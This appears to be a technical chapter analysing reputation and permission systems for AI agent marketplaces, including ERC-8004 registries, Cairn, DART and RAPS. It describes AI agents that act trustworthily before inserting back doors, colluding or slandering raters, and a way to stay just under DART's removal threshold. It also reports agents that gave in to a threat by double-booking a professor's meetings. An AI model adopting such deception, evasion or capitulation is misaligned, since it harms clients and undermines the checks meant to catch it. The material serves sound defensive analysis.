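An attacker that can replace its account after each betrayal needs only one account at a time. Friedman and Resnick studied this with a prisoner's dilemma between randomly paired players. Mutual cooperation earns each player 1, mutual defection earns 0, and a lone defector gets 2 while its partner loses 1. A fraction α of the players leaves after each round.

If players cannot change their names, the others can punish a defector by defecting against it in the next round, while it must cooperate to regain good standing. Defecting gains the player 1 now and loses it 2 in the next round if it is still there. If α is the probability that it leaves before then, it does at least as well by cooperating when 2(1 − α) ≥ 1, or α ≤ 1/2. If new names are free, a defector can return as a newcomer and avoid the punishment.

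Friedman and Resnick proved that when a few players are malicious or make occasional mistakes, no equilibrium supports much more cooperation than one in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting bad treatment. *The evolution of cooperation under cheap pseudonyms* reaches a similar conclusion with an evolutionary model. Players who judge others by reputation can defeat those who change names only by seldom cooperating with strangers, which makes the whole population worse off.

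A calculation shows how much an easy return weakens deterrence. Suppose that an agent earns 1 per honest job, does one job per period, and multiplies the value of a payoff by 0.95 for each period of delay. An honest career is worth

1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20.

A betrayal that replaces the current job and ends the agent's career is worthwhile only if it gains the agent more than 20. If the agent can return under a new name after 10 idle periods, it starts earning again in the eleventh period after the betrayal. At the time of the betrayal, this second career is worth 0.95¹¹ × 20, or about 11.4, so the betrayal is worthwhile if it gains more than 20 − 11.4, or about 8.6. The threshold is the same if the agent plans to betray a client after every return.

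The threshold is a deterrent, so it works only if the agent or its operator weighs the payoffs. An operator may also have costs and plans that the agent has no information about.

The 10 idle periods could be a probation for every new account, but then an honest newcomer's career would be worth only 0.95¹⁰ × 20, or about 12. Raising the threshold for betrayal to 15 would take 26 idle periods and reduce that value to 5.3. A softer probation gives newcomers harmless work instead of none. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, restricts newcomers to low-stakes topics until they earn the right to review others. They can build a record on those topics, though they still have to wait for better work.

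With an entry fee F and the same 10 idle periods for returning agents, the threshold becomes 8.6 + 0.57F, because the cheat pays the fee only when it returns. Restoring the threshold to 20 takes a fee of 20, which is everything an honest newcomer could expect to earn. A refundable deposit of 11.4 is enough if honest agents get it back with interest when they leave and cheats lose it, because each unit of deposit then raises the threshold by one. However, a newcomer must already have the money, and may lose it if the exchange mistakes an error for sabotage. Friedman and Resnick similarly object that fees can shut out participants who have little to gain from joining.

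They also propose an identifier that each person can obtain only once in a given arena. It hides the person's real name but prevents them from returning under a different identifier, so others can trust newcomers from the start. But a certifier must guarantee that nobody gets two. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes linking an agent's accounts on several blockchains. If an agent cuts the link to an account where it misbehaved, it loses the credit from that account but keeps the penalty. This covers a narrower case, because the penalty cannot follow an operator who opens an entirely new identity.

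### False praise and false complaints

Colluding agents can give one another high ratings and complain about their competitors. An agent can also benefit from just threatening to complain. Chugh and colleagues had one agent threaten to report a professor for discrimination unless the professor's agent cancelled an earlier commitment and accepted a particular meeting time. In some runs, a professor's agent using GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.8 moved, double-booked or shortened the earlier commitment. Threats can also suppress honest criticism. Friedman and Resnick report that eBay users hesitated to leave negative feedback because they feared getting it in return.

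One defence is to give more weight to raters who have a good standing themselves. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2003), developed this idea for file-sharing networks. Each participant i has a global trust value

t_i = (1 − a) · Σ_j c_ji · t_j + a · p_i.

Here c_ji is the share of j's positive ratings that goes to i, and p_i is the trust i receives in advance, which is zero for all but a few participants. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of this advance trust. The definition is circular, since each rater's trust depends on the trust of those who rated it. A program can compute the trust values by starting with the advance trust and applying the formula repeatedly until the values stop changing.

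Suppose the exchange trusts a veteran agent V in advance and sets a = 0.2. V gives all its praise to A. A gives 90% of its praise to V and 10% to C, which has done good work for it. C and D are accounts of the same operator and praise only each other. The trust values settle at 0.47 for V, 0.38 for A, 0.08 for C and 0.07 for D. D has almost as much trust as C, although no outsider has rated it. If A stopped praising C, both C and D would fall to zero. Without the advance trust (a = 0), C and D would eventually hold all the trust, because it would flow to them from A and never back.

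False complaints do little damage under this rule. A rater whose bad experiences with A outweigh its good ones contributes zero instead of a negative amount, so a complaint only withdraws the complainer's own support. But the values do not distinguish a bad agent from an unknown one. B starts at zero and stays there until someone with trust hires it and rates it well. The exchange must also choose in advance whom to trust, which brings back a central authority. The rule also assumes that agents who do good work rate honestly. C's 50 good jobs as a sleeper would earn it influence over other agents' scores.

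Another defence is to require evidence with each rating, such as a payment record or a failed test. This stops strangers from rating agents they never hired, but C's operator can use D to hire C. The payment goes back to the same operator, so if the exchange takes a 5% commission, a genuine receipt for a job worth 100 costs the operator only 5. Honest clients have to collect the evidence and may have to reveal what they bought. If some of them don't, B loses ratings it has earned, and such losses matter more to a newcomer because it has few ratings.

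### Cairn

Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, present Cairn, a public service that collects ratings of tools, data sources and agents. An agent checks the ratings before it uses something and adds its own rating afterwards. Cairn keeps two Beta counts that both start at 1 and lose weight with time instead of with each job. When a rating arrives after Δt days, the program computes

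a_new = 1 + (a_old − 1) · 2^(−Δt/3) + w · s

b_new = 1 + (b_old − 1) · 2^(−Δt/3) + w · (1 − s),

so old evidence loses half its weight every three days. The rating s runs from 0 for harmful to 1 for flawless. The weight w is 1 for direct use and 0.5 for inspection, but the rater chooses it, so a liar can always claim full weight.

Cairn then shrinks thinly supported scores towards 0.5. If n = a + b − 2 is the remaining evidence,

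confidence = n/(n + k)

reported score = confidence · a/(a + b) + (1 − confidence) · 0.5,

with k = 3 in the live service. A single worst possible rating of a new agent gives a/(a + b) = 1/3, a confidence of 0.25 and a reported score of 0.458. One slanderer therefore cannot ruin B.

The short memory also helps C. If C receives 50 of the worst ratings at once, its score falls to 0.05. After 16 idle days, the score is back to 0.44 and the confidence has dropped below 0.3, the level below which Cairn no longer recommends or ranks an agent as known. So C can return without changing its name, much like the agent that waits 10 periods.

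Chard and colleagues tested the formula in simulations with k = 5, each repeated 100 times. The agents followed fixed behaviours:

- Faulty agents answered correctly only some of the time. Their final scores differed from their true accuracy by 0.017 on average.
- Camouflaged agents gave a fixed number of correct answers and then only wrong ones. The system detected 95% of them during the run and the rest when the run continued for longer. Once detected, they received little work, their bad ratings faded, and other agents hired them again until new failures exposed them.
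- Colluders praised one another and gave everyone else the worst rating. The system detected them as long as they were a minority, but detection collapsed beyond that point.
- Slanderers gave every other agent the worst rating. They caused almost no false alarms while they were a minority, but near parity the system flagged nearly all honest agents.

Detection also depended on which agents got work. Chard and colleagues measured detection with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed liars and false accusations. F1 was 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when they chose in proportion to scores. When they used only partners with a score of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.2, F1 fell to 0.07, because agents without work receive no ratings. An unrated newcomer has a confidence of 0, so it would also fail that filter.

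These results depend on an honest majority, but one operator can outnumber the honest accounts if new ones are easy to create. The simulations did not include an attacker that creates new accounts, and Chard and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks remain a fundamental threat. Cairn's formula does not weight raters by their standing.

Chard and colleagues had a language model, Gemma-4-31B, rate about three comments from each of the 5,000 most active commenters on Moltbook, a platform in production. Of these agents, 73% had an average rating above 0.65 and 10% were below 0.35, mostly because of careless reasoning and self-promotion. The ratings had almost no correlation with upvotes (0.03) or with karma, the platform's own score (0.02). Claude Sonnet rated 3,306 of the comments again, and its ratings correlated with Gemma's at 0.85.

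This suggests that popularity is a poor guide to quality on Moltbook, at least as these two models judge it. But a single judge supplied the original ratings, so the case does not test what happens when raters have something to gain. It also does not show that a highly rated commenter would do honest paid work.

In a separate test, Cairn's search function was worse at finding tools with mainly bad ratings. Given a description of a task, it listed the tool that an agent had actually used among its top five results in 72% of cases for most tools, but in only 34% for the badly rated ones. An agent that finds no warning about a tool should therefore not assume that the tool is safe.

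### ERC-8004 and its public registries

ERC-8004 is a standard for recording agents' identities and feedback on public blockchains, where anyone can read them. The specification in Ethereum's *ERC 8004* describes three registries:

- The identity registry gives each agent a token with a number and an owner. The token points to a file that lists the agent's name, description and contact points. The owner can transfer the token, so a buyer acquires the agent's identity along with its feedback.
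- The reputation registry stores clients' scores with optional labels and a link to a longer file, which may contain proof of payment. Clients can revoke their feedback, and anyone can add a response.
- The validation registry records independent checks. An agent asks a validator to examine a piece of work, and the validator returns a result from 0 to 100. It might repeat the job with its own money at stake, or check a cryptographic proof or a certificate from secure hardware.

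In the first draft of *ERC-8004*, by De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), an agent authorised a client's feedback when it accepted the client's task. The later specification kept this step and warned that false identities could still inflate scores. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* that the version that went live in January 2026 dropped the authorisation step. Anyone except the agent's owner or authorised operators can now rate the agent without having hired it. An agent can therefore no longer block critics by withholding authorisation, but it also cannot prevent strangers from rating it.

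Xiong and colleagues examined all identity and feedback records on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found no live validation registry. Of 173,473 registered agents, only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that listed at least one service. Their findings on feedback were no better:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
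| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Records without proof of payment or a link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of posting one record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removal of flagged reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The coordination flag links reviewers whose accounts received their first funds from the same source. This does not prove a common owner, since unrelated people could use the same trading platform. However, the largest groups repeated the same scores and labels across many agents, which looks more like automation than independent opinion. On Base, one reviewer posted 1,181 records about a single agent.

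Even honest records are hard to combine, because some values are ratings from 0 to 100 and others are response times or revenue in dollars. The registry's summary function returns a plain average of whatever the caller selects. Because the registry accepts almost any number, a single record can move an average to almost any value. The most-rated agent had 1,552 records with an average of 99.9, and one more record with a value of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero.

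Limiting values to 0–100 would not solve the problem. To raise an average from m to τ, an attacker needs about n(τ − m)/(100 − τ) perfect ratings, where n is the number of existing ratings. An agent with 100 ratings and an average of 85 needs 50 perfect ratings to reach 90, which would cost about 14 cents on Base. A median is harder to move, but about 100 false ratings, costing about 27 cents, could still control it.

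The specification does not recommend the unfiltered average as a measure of trust. It leaves reviewer selection and more complex scoring to outside services, which Xiong and colleagues say do not yet provide them. The sums at stake are small. The median agent on Base whose payments they could trace had received only $0.70. The study did not establish that false scores had caused any losses, but it does show that a public, permanent record can be almost worthless as evidence when anyone can write to it for a fraction of a cent.

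Xiong and colleagues recommend using a fixed scale for each kind of rating, requiring evidence of a real transaction, and making influence cost more when more value is at stake. They also want to limit influence per operator instead of per account, grouping accounts by shared funding or certified identity. Grouping by funding would need no certifier, but honest newcomers who got their first funds from the same platform would be treated as one operator and share one reviewer's influence.

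## Allocating tasks from a changing record

The Contract Net protocol, which Smith published in 1980 for groups of cooperating computers, is the classic procedure for handing out work among programs. A manager with a task announces it, stating what the task involves, who is eligible, what a bid should contain and when bidding closes. Computers with spare capacity compare the open announcements and bid on those that suit them. The manager awards the task to the best bidder, which becomes the contractor, does the work and reports the result. The contractor can also split its task and announce the parts, which makes it a manager too.

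A bid in this protocol describes the bidder's current state, such as which sensors a computer has. That is enough when all the computers share a goal and describe themselves honestly. On the repair exchange, however, C can claim to be an expert in anything. The owner can correct for this by combining each bid with the bidder's score, so that awards depend partly on past results. The three steps stay the same, but each award now influences the next by producing evidence about the winner and none about the losers.

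### How early luck becomes permanent

Always picking the agent with the best score shuts newcomers out. If agent A has a settled score of about 0.90 and newcomer B starts at 0.50, B gets a task only when every established agent is busy or has fallen below 0.50, however good B is.

The rule can also choose badly between two newcomers. Suppose B succeeds in 90% of its jobs and E, another newcomer, succeeds in 70%. Both start with counts of 1 and 1, the exchange never forgets old evidence, and a tie goes to whoever did the last job. If E happens to get the first job, it keeps all the work until its failures outnumber its successes, which has a 0.3/0.7, or 43%, chance of ever happening. In the other 57% of cases, the better agent never gets a job, and the records contain no evidence of the mistake. If the exchange forgets old evidence, E will eventually have a bad enough run to lose its advantage,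 but with γ = 0.95 its score has to fall 2.7 standard deviations below its average.

Some designs strengthen the effect. In *DRF* (2025), a framework that schedules tasks by reputation and cost, agents rate one another's solutions, and ratings from agents with a high reputation count for more. An agent that gets ahead early would then get more work and more influence over its competitors' scores. If the exchange also grants write access by score, that agent would be more likely to get it.

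### Paying for information

To escape this trap, the exchange has to give some jobs to agents that don't currently look best. Suppose it reserves one job in ten for newcomers, B is the only newcomer, and B's true success rate is 95%. With γ = 0.95 and a failure penalty of 1, seven successes in a row raise B's score to 0.906, just above A's. B has a 70% chance of succeeding at all of its first seven trial jobs, which it receives over the course of 70 jobs on the exchange.

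The trial causes extra failures if B turns out to be bad. Suppose half of newcomers succeed at 95% of jobs and half at 50%, and 20 jobs are enough to tell which kind B is. A bad newcomer then causes 20 × (0.90 − 0.50) = 8 more failures than A would have. A good one saves 0.05 failures per job for as long as it works. On average, the trial reduces failures if a good newcomer does more than 160 jobs, including the trial. A busy exchange can easily exceed that number, but a client with ten repairs a year should hire A.

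A fixed quota gives promising and unpromising newcomers the same amount of work. Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, adjusts each agent's share automatically. For each job, the program draws a random success rate for every agent from the Beta distribution given by its counts, then picks the agent with the highest draw. If A has counts of 18 and 2 and B has counts of 1 and 1, B is picked 10% of the time. That rises to 19% if B succeeds at its first job and falls to 1.4% if it fails. The method explores while the evidence is thin and stops once it is clear, but a good agent that fails its first job will wait a long time for another.

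An exchange can also test newcomers without giving them real work. In the simulated job market of *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025), an agent takes a benchmark test if it trains instead of bidding or fails to win the job it wanted most, and the result updates its public reputation. Such a test poses no risk to the client, but C would pass it as easily as it completes its first 50 jobs.

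Trial work also attracts attackers. If C's operator opens nine new accounts and B has one, dividing trial jobs evenly among the accounts gives C's operator 90% of them. The exchange should therefore limit trial jobs to repairs on a private copy of the code, where it can check the result before anyone uses it.

### Agents that are never too busy

In human job markets, good workers run out of hours, so some clients have to try someone else. But an operator can run many copies of a good agent at once. Chiu and colleagues model this as capacity, the number of jobs an agent can take per round, and report that when capacity is high, the agents with the best reputations get a disproportionate share of the work.

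Chiu and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all agents get equal shares and approaches 1 if one agent gets everything. In 20 runs with 100 agents that acted at random, the coefficient was 0.70 with a single type of job and 0.24 with 64 types. Since these agents had no strategy, the concentration came from the market's rules and chance. Chiu and colleagues attribute the lower concentration with 64 types to specialisation, because their market keeps a separate reputation for each type of job and an agent that dominates one type has no advantage in another. But the number of job types and the number of reputation records changed together. A run with 64 types and a single overall reputation would show how much the separate records contribute.

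Their market also treats newcomers more generously than a starting score of 0.50 would. An agent without a record gets the average reputation of the community for that type of job:

reputation = (r + W·m)/(r + s + W),

where r and s are the discounted amounts of good and bad evidence, m is the community average and W is the weight of this starting assumption. With W = 1 and m = 0.80, B starts at 0.80, and a completely failed first job takes it down to 0.40. This gives B a real chance of early work. It would also give C a score of 0.80 every time it returned under a new name.

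### How DART chooses an agent

DART, the framework with 25 fixed weights and coefficients, combines skill, reputation and workload in one formula. For each task, its coordinating program computes a suitability for every agent:

Φ = λ₁M + λ₂ρM − λ₃L.

M measures how well the agent's skills match the task, from 0 to 1. The program computes it as the cosine similarity between a list of the agent's skill levels and a list of what the task requires. ρ is the agent's reputation and L is its current workload, both also between 0 and 1. The three weights cannot be negative and add up to 1. Because the formula multiplies ρ by M, a good reputation helps an agent only with tasks it has the skills for. The workload term stops one agent from taking every task, as limited working hours do in a human market.

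The program then turns these values into probabilities with a softmax function,

probability of agent i = exp(Φ_i) / Σ_k exp(Φ_k),

and draws an agent at random. Every agent keeps some chance of being chosen, so the rule has exploration built in.

Softmax allocation explores far too much. Suppose the weights are all 1/3 and two agents have a perfect skill match and no workload, but A has a reputation of 0.9 and C has 0.1. Their suitabilities are 0.63 and 0.37, so A gets 57% of the jobs and C gets 43%. The usual remedy is to divide the suitabilities by a temperature before applying the softmax. A temperature of 0.1 would give A about 94% and C 6%. If B, with a reputation of 0.5, were also in the pool, A would get 75%, B 20% and C 5%, which is a sensible division between a proven agent, an unknown one and a bad one.

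Kumal and colleagues print the formula without a temperature, and no choice of weights can make up for that. The highest possible suitability is λ₁ + λ₂ and the lowest is −λ₃, so two agents can differ by at most 1, and no agent can be more than e (about 2.72) times as likely to be chosen as another. In a larger pool, reputation has little effect. With equal weights, perfect matches and no workload, an agent with a reputation of zero among 19 agents at 0.8 would still get 3.9% of the jobs, compared with 5% if jobs were assigned at random.

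The paper's overview of the architecture describes a different rule, in which the program assigns each task to the agent with the highest suitability. This would mean no exploration. The two rules treat B in opposite ways, and the paper does not make clear which one produced the results.

After each job, the program computes an anomaly score from 0 to 1. In the test with malicious agents, failure made up 30% of this score, poor quality and failed verification 25% each, and skill mismatch and lateness 10% each. Reputation then follows a moving average with two extra penalties:

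ρ_new = η·ρ_old + (1 − η)·(P − κΩ − μΨ),

with the result limited to the range from 0 to 1. P combines success, quality, skill match and verification, with a deduction for lateness. Ω is the share of all the agent's past jobs that failed, and Ψ is its average anomaly score over its most recent jobs. A single failed job therefore lowers the score in three ways, through P, Ω and Ψ. The effect on Ψ disappears once the job leaves the window, but Ω has no forgetting factor, so a long record protects an agent here much as it protects a sleeper under a Beta score without forgetting.

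The reward formula in Kumal and colleagues' paper adds a term for token consumption, so an agent would earn more by padding its work. They write that rewards reflect token efficiency, that is, how little text the model needs to process for a given result. Subtracting the term instead of adding it would fix the formula.

### What the tests of DART support

Kumal and colleagues tested the framework with 19 agents on 150 tasks, including database queries, operating-system commands and simulated household chores. All agents started with a reputation of 0.50, and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, judged the quality of their work. Six versions of the system each ran five times with different random seeds.

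The last column of the table gives the full system's lead and an approximate 95% interval for it, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations on the assumption that the runs were independent:

| Version | Tasks completed successfully | Lead of the full system, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Skill match only | 89.07 ± 2.14% | 4.3 (1.1 to 7.5) |
| Skill and reputation | 90.40 ± 1.92% | 2.9 (−0.1 to 6.0) |
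| Skill, reputation and workload | 90.93 ± 3.08% | 2.4 (−1.5 to 6.3) |
| Full system without incentives | 90.10 ± 1.53% | 3.2 (0.4 to 6.0) |
| Full system without anomaly detection | 91.60 ± 2.48% | 1.7 (−1.7 to 5.2) |
| Full system | 93.33 ± 2.26% | – |

The five runs support the claim that the full system beats skill matching alone, by roughly six tasks in 150. Adding reputation to skill matching raised success by 1.3 points, but the interval runs from −1.6 to 4.3, so the runs do not show that reputation helps by itself. All versions used the same five seeds, so comparing them seed by seed might be more precise, but the published table gives only averages and standard deviations.

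Given the softmax formula, reputation should have only a small effect. In the examples Kumal and colleagues give, reputations rose from 0.50 to between 0.75 and 0.80. With equal weights, a difference of 0.3 makes one agent only about 10% more likely to be chosen than another. Kumal and colleagues also found that changing the weights in the suitability formula hardly affected performance, which they took as a sign of robustness. It could equally mean that the choice of agent made little difference to the outcome.

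The apparent benefit of incentives is harder to explain. The system calculates a payment for each job but does not use it in the formulas for suitability or reputation. Removing the payment should therefore make no difference unless the agents work harder for pay, and the paper describes no way for them to do so. With five comparisons in the table, an interval that barely excludes zero may do so by chance.

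### Malicious agents in DART

In a second simulation, Kumal and colleagues added three malicious agents, Alpha, Beta and Gamma, to the 19 honest ones. From round 30, Alpha corrupted 70% of its work, Beta all of it and Gamma 60%. The program permanently removed any agent whose average anomaly score over its last five jobs reached 0.65. It had removed Beta by round 32, Alpha by round 41 and Gamma by round 50, and it removed no honest agents. Checks on the output stopped 99.3% of the corrupted work before other agents could use it. The overall success rate fell from 100% before the attack to 87.6% in rounds 30–64, then recovered to 99.8%.

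The removals account for most of the reduction in tasks given to malicious agents. In the first 50 rounds, these agents received 12.4% of all tasks. Random assignment among the agents still in the pool would have given them about 11%, assuming equal numbers of tasks per round. So there is no sign that falling reputations reduced their share of tasks before the program removed them.

Beta's reputation at round 30 was 0.50, the neutral starting value, even though the delay before the attack was meant to let the malicious agents build up trust. We can therefore learn little from the simulation about a sleeper like C, which attacks from a score of 0.9 or more. The success rates before and after the attack are also surprisingly high, given that the same 19 agents managed only 93% in the main test. Kumal and colleagues do not explain the difference, and they say that the tasks and settings were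 consistent between the two tests.

An attacker that knows the threshold could avoid removal altogether. Suppose C matches its tasks well and spoils exactly three of every five jobs. Even if each spoiled job gets the worst possible marks for success, quality, verification and lateness, C's average stays below 0.6. Kumal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test such attackers. Gamma spoiled its work at the same average rate but at random, so four bad jobs eventually fell within one window of five.

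The window length and the threshold both affect how soon the rule catches attackers. In a separate simulation, lengthening the window from 3 jobs to 20 raised the average delay before detection from 6 to 48 rounds. The choice of threshold involved a trade-off between fast detection and keeping honest agents. A threshold of 0.35 cut the delay to 7 rounds but removed 13.2% of honest agents by mistake, while thresholds of 0.55 and above removed none, with delays of up to 16 rounds.

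### A similar scheme on a blockchain

An earlier design by Qi, Zhu and colleagues has almost the same structure. *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* scores agents by skill match plus reputation minus workload, and programs on a blockchain record the bids, awards and new scores. Here too, the text describes a random choice by softmax, but the algorithm and the worked example give each task to the agent with the highest score.

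In a simulation by Qi and colleagues, 20 agents built on GPT-4 took on five household tasks per round for 50 rounds. Success rose from 80% in the first round to 94% in the last, which they attribute to the feedback between reputation, skill and task selection. But no agent carried out the tasks, and a formula decided each outcome at random, with a probability that depended on skill match and workload but not on reputation. The simulated agents had no hidden reliability that a high reputation could reveal.

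The reputations also barely changed, starting at 0.50 and ending between 0.43 and 0.56, so they gave the program little basis for choosing between agents. (A log in the same paper has an agent at 0.84 in round 31, although the paper reports that no agent passed 0.8.) The improvement more likely came from agents learning to bid more selectively. They bid on 92% of tasks in the first round and 55% from round 40 on. The simulation had no comparison run that ignored reputation, so it cannot show whether reputation contributed anything.

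### Local reputations in RAPS

DART and the blockchain scheme both keep one official score per agent. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RAPS, which has no central allocator and no shared score. Each agent has a subscription, such as "Python expert", that describes the kind of message it can handle. When an agent finishes a step, it publishes the result without naming a recipient. The sender's broker, a matching program, compares the message with the other agents' subscriptions and forwards it to the closest match. Agents can also rewrite their subscriptions as the work develops. Unlike in Contract Net, agents don't have to bid, because their subscriptions act as standing offers.

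Each agent keeps Beta counts for every agent it deals with. When it receives a message, a language model checks the message for errors or misuse of tools and adds the verdict to the sender's counts, where old evidence loses weight over time. The agent can also ask others about their experience. It divides the difference between each report and its own estimate by their combined uncertainty, and normally ignores the report if the result is too large. It adds accepted reports at reduced weight so that they cannot outweigh its own observations. The broker then avoids agents with a bad reputation.

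This filter blocks slander, but it can also block a warning. Suppose A has had 50 good jobs from C, and B is the first to find a back door. B's report differs sharply from A's opinion, so A ignores it unless B has already earned A's trust as a witness. (As printed, the formula gets this exception backwards. A witness's rating rises each time its report deviates, yet the rule accepts witnesses with a high rating.)

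Li, Zhang and colleagues tested RAPS on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning, with a growing number of agents prompted to mislead the others. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Team | RAPS without reputation | RAPS |
|---|---|---|
| 5 honest | 86.9 | 88.2 |
| 4 honest, 1 malicious | 83.7 | 87.6 |
| 3 honest, 2 malicious | 69.3 | 84.3 |
| 2 honest, 3 malicious | 33.3 | 83.0 |
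| 5 honest, 5 malicious | 53.6 | 86.3 |

In RAPS, reputation added about one point in an honest team and 50 points in a team with a malicious majority. In Cairn, the public rating service, by contrast, detection collapsed once colluders were in the majority. The difference is probably that RAPS agents check the work themselves and give other agents' opinions less weight. With two honest agents and three malicious ones, RAPS scored 83.0%, the same as a single agent reasoning step by step on the same test. Reputation seems to have let the honest agents ignore the malicious ones, which left them about as good as one agent working alone.

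That defence requires a checker that can recognise bad work. In this test, the checkers ran on the same commercial model as the workers and could often have answered the questions themselves. A client on the exchange hires an agent because it cannot do the repair, and it may not spot a well-hidden back door either. The RAPS agents also served one user and had no rival operators, and none of them behaved well to gain trust before misbehaving.

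Puppeteer, a system in which one controller directs the other agents, fell from 84.3% to 13.7% when the attack targeted the controller, but only to 77.8% when it targeted one of the other agents. An exchange with a single allocator is vulnerable in the same way. Local reputations avoid this weakness, but each one rests on less evidence. Twenty agents need up to 380 separate records instead of 20, and B would have to prove itself to each of the other 19, except where they accept one another's reports.

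### Passing a job to someone better

Agents could also find the right worker by passing tasks along. In *AgentSociety* (Kesari and Kesari, 2026), an agent can delegate a request to a neighbour in its network, which can delegate it again. The idea comes from liquid democracy, in which voters may pass their vote to someone they trust, who may pass it on in turn. Kesari and Kesari prove that, under their payment rule, it is in an agent's interest to delegate to a more competent neighbour. In equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone, payments reflect how much each agent contributes to the result.

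On the exchange, this would remove B's incentive to keep a database migration that it cannot do. But B would still need some kind of record to learn which of its neighbours is better at migrations. If all agents rely on similar records, the tasks they delegate may end up with the same agent, and the problem of early luck would return.

Concentration can also make group decisions worse. Suppose 101 agents vote on whether a repair is safe, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all delegate to one agent that is right 70% of the time, the group's accuracy falls to 70%. The advantage of voting shrinks if many agents run on the same model and make the same mistakes.

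*Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a review of AI agents and blockchains, cites a proof by Kahng and colleagues that no delegation rule based only on local information can guarantee both that delegation improves on direct voting and that it does no harm. A later result it cites suggests that the harmful cases are unlikely under realistic patterns of delegation. In experiments by Campbell and colleagues, however, participants delegated two to three times as often as theory predicted, and liquid democracy did worse than a simple majority vote. The review warns that a single capable agent could collect delegations from many users.

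### Auctions and unequal budgets

An auction gives B a way in that does not depend on a quota, since B can offer a lower price. In their baseline market, Chiu and colleagues rank bids by

reputation^0.6 × (client's budget/bid)^0.4,

plus some random noise. If A has a reputation of 0.9 and bids the full budget, B at 0.5 has to bid (0.5/0.9)^1.5, or 41% of the budget, to draw level. B pays for its own trial this way, and the client gets a discount for the extra risk.

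Price mattered a great deal when Chiu and colleagues had eight language models and two simple fixed strategies compete in this market. Over ten runs of 100 rounds, GPT-OSS-120B won the largest market share, 15.0%, with winning bids that averaged 55% of the budget. Gemini 2.5 Flash spent 13% of its rounds on training and had the highest average reputation, but its share was only 10.9%. One of the fixed strategies had almost the same reputation and a share of 5.2%. The models date from 2025, but the result shows that a good record does not guarantee a large share of awards when price also counts.

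When Chiu and colleagues published the winning prices after each round of the auction, agents undercut one another, and late winning bids averaged 61% of the budget instead of 71%. Agents also tended to train less, though this effect varied with the settings. Paying by the quality of the work instead of a flat fee roughly doubled the clients' benefit, from 0.31 to 0.66 on the market's own scale. The simulation did not include collusion or false feedback, so it cannot show how C would affect such an auction.

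Competing on low bids favours operators with money. C's operator can work at a loss until C has a good record, and treat the loss as the cost of a later attack. An independent developer with an equally good agent may not be able to afford to do even the first few jobs at a loss.

The problem is worse when agents bid for scarce resources such as computing time, because the highest bid then reflects wealth as well as need. If A has 1,000 credits and B has 10, A can win a slot that is worth 20 credits to A and 50 to B. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes auctions for dividing resources among agents and suggests giving each user's agent the same initial amount of a virtual currency. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who argued that an auction is fair if everyone enters it with equal purchasing power.

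Equal budgets would let B outbid A for the slot. But if agents kept what they earned, A would win more jobs and enter the next auction with a larger budget. Renewing the budgets regularly would prevent this but weaken the reward for good work. The exchange would also have to grant budgets per user or operator rather than per account, because otherwise C's operator could multiply its purchasing power by opening more accounts.

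## Permissions that widen and narrow with conduct

An agent that wins a repair job also needs permission to carry it out. Giving the wrong agent write access to the shared repository can harm every client, whereas a badly allocated job usually harms only one. One possible safeguard is to tie permissions to reputation, so that only agents with good records get write access and they lose it if their records worsen.

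### How access control works

Zhou and Zhang's (2026) survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, starts from two long-standing principles of computer security. Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. Complete mediation means checking every protected operation. On the exchange, a gate in the software would check each write to the repository, even if it had approved a write by the same agent a minute earlier.

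With role-based access, an administrator gives each agent a role, such as "repairer", and every agent in that role has the same permissions. With attribute-based access, the gate checks properties of the agent, including its reputation score, as well as properties of the resource and the situation when the request arrives. For example, it might allow a write if the agent's score is at least 0.80 and the file belongs to the agent's current job.

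A gate can also accept tokens, digital credentials that specify what the holder may do and for how long. A token for one repair might expire after an hour. If the agent delegates part of the job, it can pass on a token with fewer permissions than its own, but not more. Short-lived tokens stop old permissions from piling up, although an agent can still do a lot of damage in an hour.

How much privilege a task requires depends on how the agent does it. Zhou and Zhang compare two ways of writing a report, one that processes approved records locally and one that sends a larger dataset to an outside service. Granting only the permissions the second plan needs would still expose more data than the report requires. Similarly, an agent on the exchange can edit the shared repository directly or prepare a change on a private copy and submit it for review. The exchange should therefore check that B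 needs write access before considering whether B has earned it.

### Fixed permissions and changing reliability

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) describe a "trust-authorization mismatch" in *SoK*, a survey of agent security. A system typically checks an agent at login and then leaves its permissions unchanged, even though the agent's reliability changes with what it reads. For example, an agent with permission to read email can use it to summarise meeting notes, but after reading a malicious message, the agent can use the same permission to collect password-reset links.

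Shi and colleagues propose comparing trust with risk before every action:

trust in the action / risk of the action ≥ θ.

Trust is the product of five scores between 0 and 1, for the source of the agent's information, the model's confidence, the consistency of its conclusions, the origin of the tool, and the safety of what the tool returns. Risk is the highest of three scores, for the confidentiality of the data, the difficulty of undoing the action, and how far the damage could spread. If the ratio of trust to risk is high, the agent acts on its own. If it is intermediate, the system asks a person, and if it is low, the system refuses.

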